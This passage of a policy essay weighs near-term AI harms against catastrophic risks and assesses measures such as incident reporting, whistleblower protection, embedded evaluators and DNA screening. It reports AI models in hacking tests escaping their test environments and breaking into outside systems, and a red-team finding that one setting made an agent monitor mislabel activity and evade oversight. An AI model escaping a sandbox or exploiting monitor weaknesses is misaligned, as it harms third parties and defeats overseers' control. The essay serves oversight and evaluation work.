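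The evidence that attention to present harms displaces work on future risks is no better. Newsom could have signed SB 1047 as well as his deepfake laws. Britain's institute kept its work on loss of control when it stopped working on bias, and Kyle wrote in his letter that the country "cannot afford to ignore" risks from the models themselves. This complaint is also harder to check than its opposite, because applicants rejected through bias can be counted, at least in principle, while a lack of preparation may go unnoticed until disaster strikes.

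### How well each link holds

Warnings of catastrophe make the public more afraid of catastrophe but leave its concern about present harms roughly unchanged. Far risks compete more with present harms for officials' attention, since the Bletchley summit did put far risks first. Attention only partly determines what work gets done. Attention to catastrophe brought money and staff to Britain's AI Safety Institute, but lawmakers in California and Europe kept legislating about deepfakes while they argued about frontier models.

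The third link has the least support. The best candidate is the institute's decision to narrow its scope in early 2024, when its small staff had to choose what to work on, and the work affected had only just begun. Showing displacement on a larger scale would require budgets and staff numbers by topic, from before and after 2023, for the laboratories, funders and ministries concerned. Counts of papers and speeches are a poor substitute. Until those figures exist, critics who want more work on bias can make a stronger case by asking for it directly than by asking others to stop talking about extinction.

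## Whether some actions are good on both horizons

Someone who works on biased hiring software and someone who fears human extinction may want some of the same measures. Fixing flaws in a hospital's software, for example, makes it harder to break into, both for criminals this year and for a more capable AI agent in 2028. An action is robustly good if it is better than doing nothing under every plausible view of the risks and of how to weigh the present against the future. Some measures probably meet this standard, but often by a small margin, and several help present victims much less than future ones.

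### Three tests that give different answers

People who call a policy "robust" may mean that it beats doing nothing whatever happens, that it will never be a very bad choice, or that it does best on average. An invented example, in which doing nothing has a value of zero, shows how these tests can disagree.

| Action | Value if a severe risk is near | Value if it is not | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
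| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Require incident reports | 25 | 2 | 35 |
| Restrict releases | 60 | −30 | 32 |

Incident reporting is robustly good, meaning it is better than doing nothing whether or not a severe risk is near. Restricting releases is not, because it deprives people of useful models for no gain if no severe risk is near.

Regret is how much less an action achieves than the best action in the table would have achieved in the same circumstances. If a severe risk is near, reporting achieves 25 and restriction achieves 60, so choosing reporting carries a regret of 35. If it is not near, restriction achieves −30 and reporting achieves 2, so choosing restriction carries a regret of 32. A planner who wants to minimize the largest possible regret should therefore restrict releases, although that is the only action in the table that can do harm.

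The average depends on the probability *p* that a severe risk is near:

- reporting is worth 25*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 23*p*
- restriction is worth 60*p* − 30(1 − *p*) = 90*p* − 30

Restriction is better when *p* is above 32/67, or about 48%. If *p* is only 10%, reporting is worth 4.3 and restriction −21.

The 48% figure matters only if a government must choose between reporting and restrictions, and usually it can do both. If the values of the two policies add up, doing both is worth 85 when the risk is near and −28 when it is not, which is better than restrictions alone in either case. A government that already requires reports gains on average from adding restrictions when *p* is above a third. People who disagree about restrictions can therefore adopt the reporting rule while they continue to debate them.

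### Looking for the cases in which a plan fails

An average is little use to people whose estimates of *p* differ by a factor of ten. Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, how actions lead to results, or how much the results matter. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed robust decision making for such situations. Analysts start with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. They test it in a computer model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and find those in which it does badly. Then they revise the plan to handle those cases better and test it again. Water agencies have used this method to plan for droughts. Analysts usually accept a plan that does reasonably well in most futures, which is a lower standard than requiring it to be better than doing nothing in all of them.

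In the invented example, incident reporting is weakest when no severe risk is near, where it is worth only 2. If the paperwork proved more burdensome than expected and lowered that value by 3, to −1, reporting would no longer be robustly good. An analyst who noticed this might suggest exempting small companies. Water planners have decades of river records to put into their models, but records of AI incidents are few and recent, so for AI the method is probably more useful for finding weak points than for producing numbers.

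People also disagree about values. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for policy changes that make sense from many moral and political starting points. For instance, however much someone values international cooperation today, they have reason to value it more if a technology race could end in catastrophe. This approach produces much less agreement about how fast to develop superintelligence. People who care a lot about their own survival may want it soon enough to save them, as in the models of the best delay.

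### Whether anyone can know the far effects

The test assumes that people can tell whether an action's distant effects are good. Helping a stranger across the road may change who is born a century later, but there is no more reason to expect a tyrant than a great doctor. Greaves, in *Cluelessness*, calls this simple cluelessness and argues that people may treat such effects as cancelling out. Complex cluelessness arises when somebody has real reasons to expect large effects in both directions and no good way to weigh them. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) rejects this distinction and concludes that the problem is worse than Greaves believes.

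A law on incident reporting might provide the warning that prevents a disaster, or it might lead the public to believe that somebody has the problem under control.

Mogensen (2019) draws a stronger conclusion in *Maximal cluelessness*. The paper compares a charity that saves a child from malaria for about $5,000 with one that grants a sick child's wish for about $7,500. The first seems obviously better, but saving lives also affects population, growth and technology for centuries, and nobody knows whether those effects are good on balance. Under one rule Mogensen considers, people whose beliefs are too vague to give a single probability should exclude an option only if some alternative does better on every probability they take seriously. It may then be permissible to give to either charity.

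In the invented example, suppose someone can say only that *p* is between 30% and 60%. Mogensen's rule then permits either reporting or restriction, since each is better over part of the range. It excludes doing nothing, because reporting is better throughout. But suppose reports might also make everyone careless, which would make their value −20. If *p* is 10%, reporting is worse on average than doing nothing once the chance of this is above about 18%. The rule therefore allows someone who cannot exclude a 20% chance to do nothing. Almost any measure fails to be robustly good if enough views count as plausible, so a claim that an action is robustly good is only as strong as the reasons for leaving views out.

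In a talk, Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, showed how a new argument can reverse a plan instead of merely adjusting it. He compared this to a hiker who discovers that the magnet in the compass has come loose. One of his examples is money for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules:

1. Fund it, because it could bring better medicine and cleaner energy.
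2. Don't, because it could also produce terrible weapons.
3. Fund it, because otherwise less responsible people will develop it first.
4. Don't, because the responsible people are already ahead, and more money only shortens the time to prepare.
5. Fund it, because nobody prepares seriously until a large project has begun.

He continued for several more steps and saw no reason to think he had reached the last one. He was also unsure whether preventing small disasters is always good, since a small one may lead people to guard against a large one. That doubt applies to several of the measures below. For instance, if an outside evaluator had prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably not have paused its training.

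Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, replies that a best guess can be the right guide for now even if it is fragile, meaning that further study might change it a great deal. The remedy is to study the large uncertain effect, such as how population size affects technological progress, before refining the estimate of how many children are saved. For AI, that would mean finding out whether safety disclosures make companies and voters complacent. *Should you go with your best guess?* argues instead that questions about distant effects may sometimes have no answer, in which case more research need not produce one.

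Nobody knows the distant effects of doing nothing either, so cluelessness does not justify inaction. Bostrom's remedies include avoiding hasty and irrevocable acts, improving humanity's capacity to think such questions through, and paying more attention to near-term objectives. The more somebody doubts that anyone can predict the far future, the stronger the case for dealing with present harms, whose victims are at least known. These doubts therefore weaken the case for a measure with a clear benefit this year less than the case for one whose benefits all come later.

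### Six candidates

Six measures come up often, and each has a plausible way of helping on both horizons.

| Action | Near harm it could reduce | Far risk it could reduce | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | repeated failures that injure users or outside companies | missed warnings that people are losing control of AI | staff time and lawsuits |
| Whistleblower protection | dangers to users that a company conceals | dangers in models that only insiders have seen | little, apart from some leaked secrets |
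| Embedded outside evaluators | break-ins by AI agents during testing | hidden misbehaviour by models that do AI research | scarce experts' time |
| Protecting weights from theft | criminals running a stolen model without safeguards | a hostile state gaining frontier abilities at once | slower and less convenient research |
| Screening DNA orders | dangerous orders by people who did not use AI | a pandemic that AI helped somebody start | experts' time spent on false alarms |
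| Faster repair of software flaws | theft, fraud and ransomware | very large attacks by AI agents | maintainers' time |

### Reporting incidents and protecting people who speak up

Nolan (2026) observes in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies still largely decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 mostly requires a report only after someone has been harmed.

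Events in the summer of 2026 gave some evidence that earlier incident reports would be useful. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic revealed that models in its own hacking tests had reached the internet through badly configured test environments and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had not noticed these incidents at first. In August, news emerged of a similar mistake at Meta. If one company had reported such a mistake promptly, the others could have checked their own test environments.

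A reporting duty is most likely to backfire by discouraging companies from looking for incidents. If a careful company finds and reports 20 incidents while a careless one finds two, the careless one seems safer. Lawyers may also warn a company against writing down anything that a plaintiff could use. Aviation deals with this partly by keeping many reports of near misses confidential and limiting punishment for those who file them. The same protections from an AI regulator would encourage reports about loss of control, but they could also deprive families suing over a chatbot of evidence. So even a reporting duty can create a conflict between addressing present harms and reducing future risks, depending on who may read the reports. A regulator could reduce the conflict by keeping reports of near misses confidential but not reports of injuries.

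Staff often know about dangers that a company does not report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recalls that when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI relented after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but the risks that worried him and his colleagues were not yet illegal.

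Protecting staff who raise safety concerns would help people worried about present harms just as much. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her raising concerns about child safety and objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders can hardly tell who is right. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had also fired three safety researchers, citing a "breach of trust". The three accused the company of putting its corporate interests ahead of safety. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that they also said their dismissal would frighten other safety staff into silence. OpenAI stands by its decision to fire them.

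A weak whistleblower law could leave the person who relies on it worse off than no law would. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed whom it protects. The law's strongest protections cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team might report a danger, assuming that the law protects her, and lose her job. Extending the protection to all staff and contractors would have only small drawbacks. Some disclosures will be mistaken or reveal secrets, but a confidential channel to a government office would limit the damage.

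### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with roughly the access of an employee. Outside testers have usually received only a nearly finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

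The evidence comes from two short trials, both described by Charnock and colleagues. In March 2026 an employee of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent three weeks attacking the systems with which Anthropic monitors its own AI agents. The employee found several unknown weaknesses, including a setting that, when changed, made the system mislabel an agent's activity, which was then much less likely to be monitored. METR thought that anyone unfamiliar with Anthropic's infrastructure was unlikely to notice this. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They could not question the model involved, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

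Both companies have since gone further. Anthropic began giving a METR team employee-like access in October, and METR will publish its results. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information would help attackers or competitors if made public, so outsiders must examine it and report their conclusions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-like access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for models that try to undermine the company's control. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.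 Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, so they can at least see where evidence is missing.

This work would immediately benefit companies that might otherwise suffer a break-in, but chatbot users have less to gain so far. Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what those agents may do, and alignment. That may be the right order, but the same access would also let an evaluator check whether a chatbot reinforces delusions. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could neglect the harms that affect people most and protect companies more than the public.

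The main danger is that evaluators come to depend on the companies they judge. More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a call for companies to use evaluators that they do not own, that have no other significant business with them and whose payment does not depend on the findings. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the Forum's more detailed standard for missing recent jobs and pending job offers at the company under review. He adds that it cannot stop an evaluator from softening a report to be invited back. His fictional evaluator, who is offered a job at four times his salary during an evaluation, is an exaggerated example of a real pressure. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four evaluators, for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly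 declined.

American banking partly protects its examiners' independence by barring some senior examiners from taking a job with a bank they supervised until a year has passed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit and fund AI evaluators, because companies now choose their own. If a company can neither pick nor drop its evaluator, the evaluator has much less to lose by writing a harsh report.

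Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet during hacking tests that outsiders ran with some safeguards reduced. Embedded evaluations carry a similar risk, though these tests were of a different kind.

The main drawback is the expert time required. Few organisations can do this work, and they may have to take people away from testing models before release. That could be a poor use of their time if companies ignore the findings. As Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes, evaluations without enough access, resources or influence "may not amount to much". Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least quarterly and to take serious unresolved problems to the company's board, and eventually to the government. Without a process like this, the evaluations may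 mainly serve to make a company's next safety report more reassuring.

### Locks on model weights

Protecting model weights from theft involves less of a trade-off between present and future risks than most measures do. It keeps a model away from criminals this year and from hostile states later. Any agreement to slow AI development is also less useful if somebody can steal the results.

Good evidence about the present state of security is scarce. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, reports that 16 companies scored an average of 17% for keeping their voluntary pledges on securing model weights, and that 11 of them scored zero. These figures are second-hand, and a low score may partly reflect a company's sensible decision to keep its defences secret.

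Secrecy could also make this measure backfire, because a company can use security as a reason to keep evaluators out or to dismiss employees who talk to outsiders. Charnock and colleagues argue that good security and outside scrutiny can support each other, since an evaluator who works on the premises with a company computer exposes less than one who connects over the internet. The strictest protection is expensive and slows research, so requiring it for every model would favour the largest companies. Limiting the requirement to frontier models would avoid most of that problem. Security does not protect the public from what the model's owner decides to do with it.

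### DNA orders and software repairs

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers already do this voluntarily. Screening works whether the customer got help from an open model, a closed one or a textbook, so it can reduce the danger without taking models away from anyone.

Screening DNA orders does almost nothing about the harms AI causes now. Its present benefit is protection against dangerous orders from people who did not use AI, and such orders are probably very rare. If screening is good on both horizons, it is because it is cheap. In 2025 researchers led by a team at Microsoft used AI to redesign known toxins on a computer and found that screening software missed many of the new sequences. Updates then caught most of them. Gaps between suppliers are harder to fix, since an attacker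 needs only one company that doesn't screen, or a machine to make DNA in their own laboratory. A partial scheme could therefore make people feel safer than they are. The cost falls mainly on suppliers, who must pay experts to review false alarms, and is hardest for small suppliers to bear.

Faster repair of software flaws has the best claim to being good on both horizons. A patch stops human criminals and AI agents equally well, and it protects users as soon as they install it. The case for this work doesn't depend on forecasts or require agreement among AI companies, but the work does need more people, as the backlog in Anthropic's ledger showed.

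Repairs can still do harm. A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, which endangers everyone who is slow to install it, and a hurried patch may break something else. Maintainers could also come to depend on AI tools that a few companies own and can withdraw, as happened briefly in June 2026. Paying maintainers, and helping hospitals and small companies install updates, would avoid much of this. The money would be useful even if AI made no further progress, though software repair would not stop a pathogen.

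### Two objections

Measures that almost everyone can accept may be far too weak if the risk is severe. Lifland supports mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and public disclosure of serious incidents, but he also wants a much longer slowdown because he thinks nobody is close to knowing how to control a superintelligent system. In the invented example, a government that only requires reports gives up 60 points of protection when the risk is near. If Lifland is right about the danger, these measures are a small part of what is needed, which is a reason to add to them. He does not argue for scaling them back.

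More worryingly, support for mild measures could postpone harder ones. On 29 September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax" earlier that month. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two binding safety bills. A politician who has just announced an accord can say the problem is already being handled.

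The timing does not show that the accord stopped the bills, because opponents might have blocked them anyway. Tokson and colleagues expect the opposite effect, because legislators find it easier to amend a law than to pass a new one. California's experience fits their view slightly better. The state passed a disclosure law in 2025, and a year later legislators there and in Congress were proposing much stronger rules, although the incidents of that summer probably mattered more than the earlier law. Supporters of a mild measure can reduce the danger of delay by attaching a date or a trigger, such as a duty to reconsider restrictions after a certain number of serious incidents.

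### Keeping later options open

The best argument for these measures may be that they improve a later decision. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should prepare to regulate AI before they know whether strict rules are necessary. They recommend reporting duties, whistleblower protection, testing capacity, security standards for weights, and legal definitions that officials can update quickly. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, with very little burden on companies or innovation. Winter and Bullock want governments to start now because competent institutions take years to build, and it may be too late to begin once the danger is obvious.

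In the invented example, suppose a year of incident reports would reveal whether a severe risk is near, and restrictions imposed then would still be worth 40 of the original 60. Reporting first and restricting only if necessary is worth 25 + 40 = 65 if the risk is near and 2 if it is not. Doing both now is worth 85 if the risk is near and −28 if it is not. Waiting for the reports before restricting is better if the chance that the risk is near is below 60%. But if a year's delay reduces the value of restrictions to 10, waiting is better only if that chance is below about 38%.

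The calculation assumes that the reports are informative and that the government acts on them quickly. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. If officials wait for the warning before writing a law, hiring engineers and finding a way to inspect data centres, the delay will be much longer than a year. Doing that work beforehand gives them a choice they would not otherwise have. The laboratory employees' letter of July 2026 asked for something similar. Notebookcheck, a technology site, stresses that the signatories wanted a way to verify a slowdown rather than rely on promises.

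People who distrust the government have a serious objection to this plan, because officials can misuse new powers, and the June order against Fable 5 came with little explanation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models through a defined procedure that avoids "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". Lifland agrees that it should have this power, but doubts that any procedure can avoid disputed judgements while the science of measuring these risks is so poor. Better measurement would be useful whoever is right, but the power to block models is robustly good only for people who trust the officials who would hold it or a court to restrain them.
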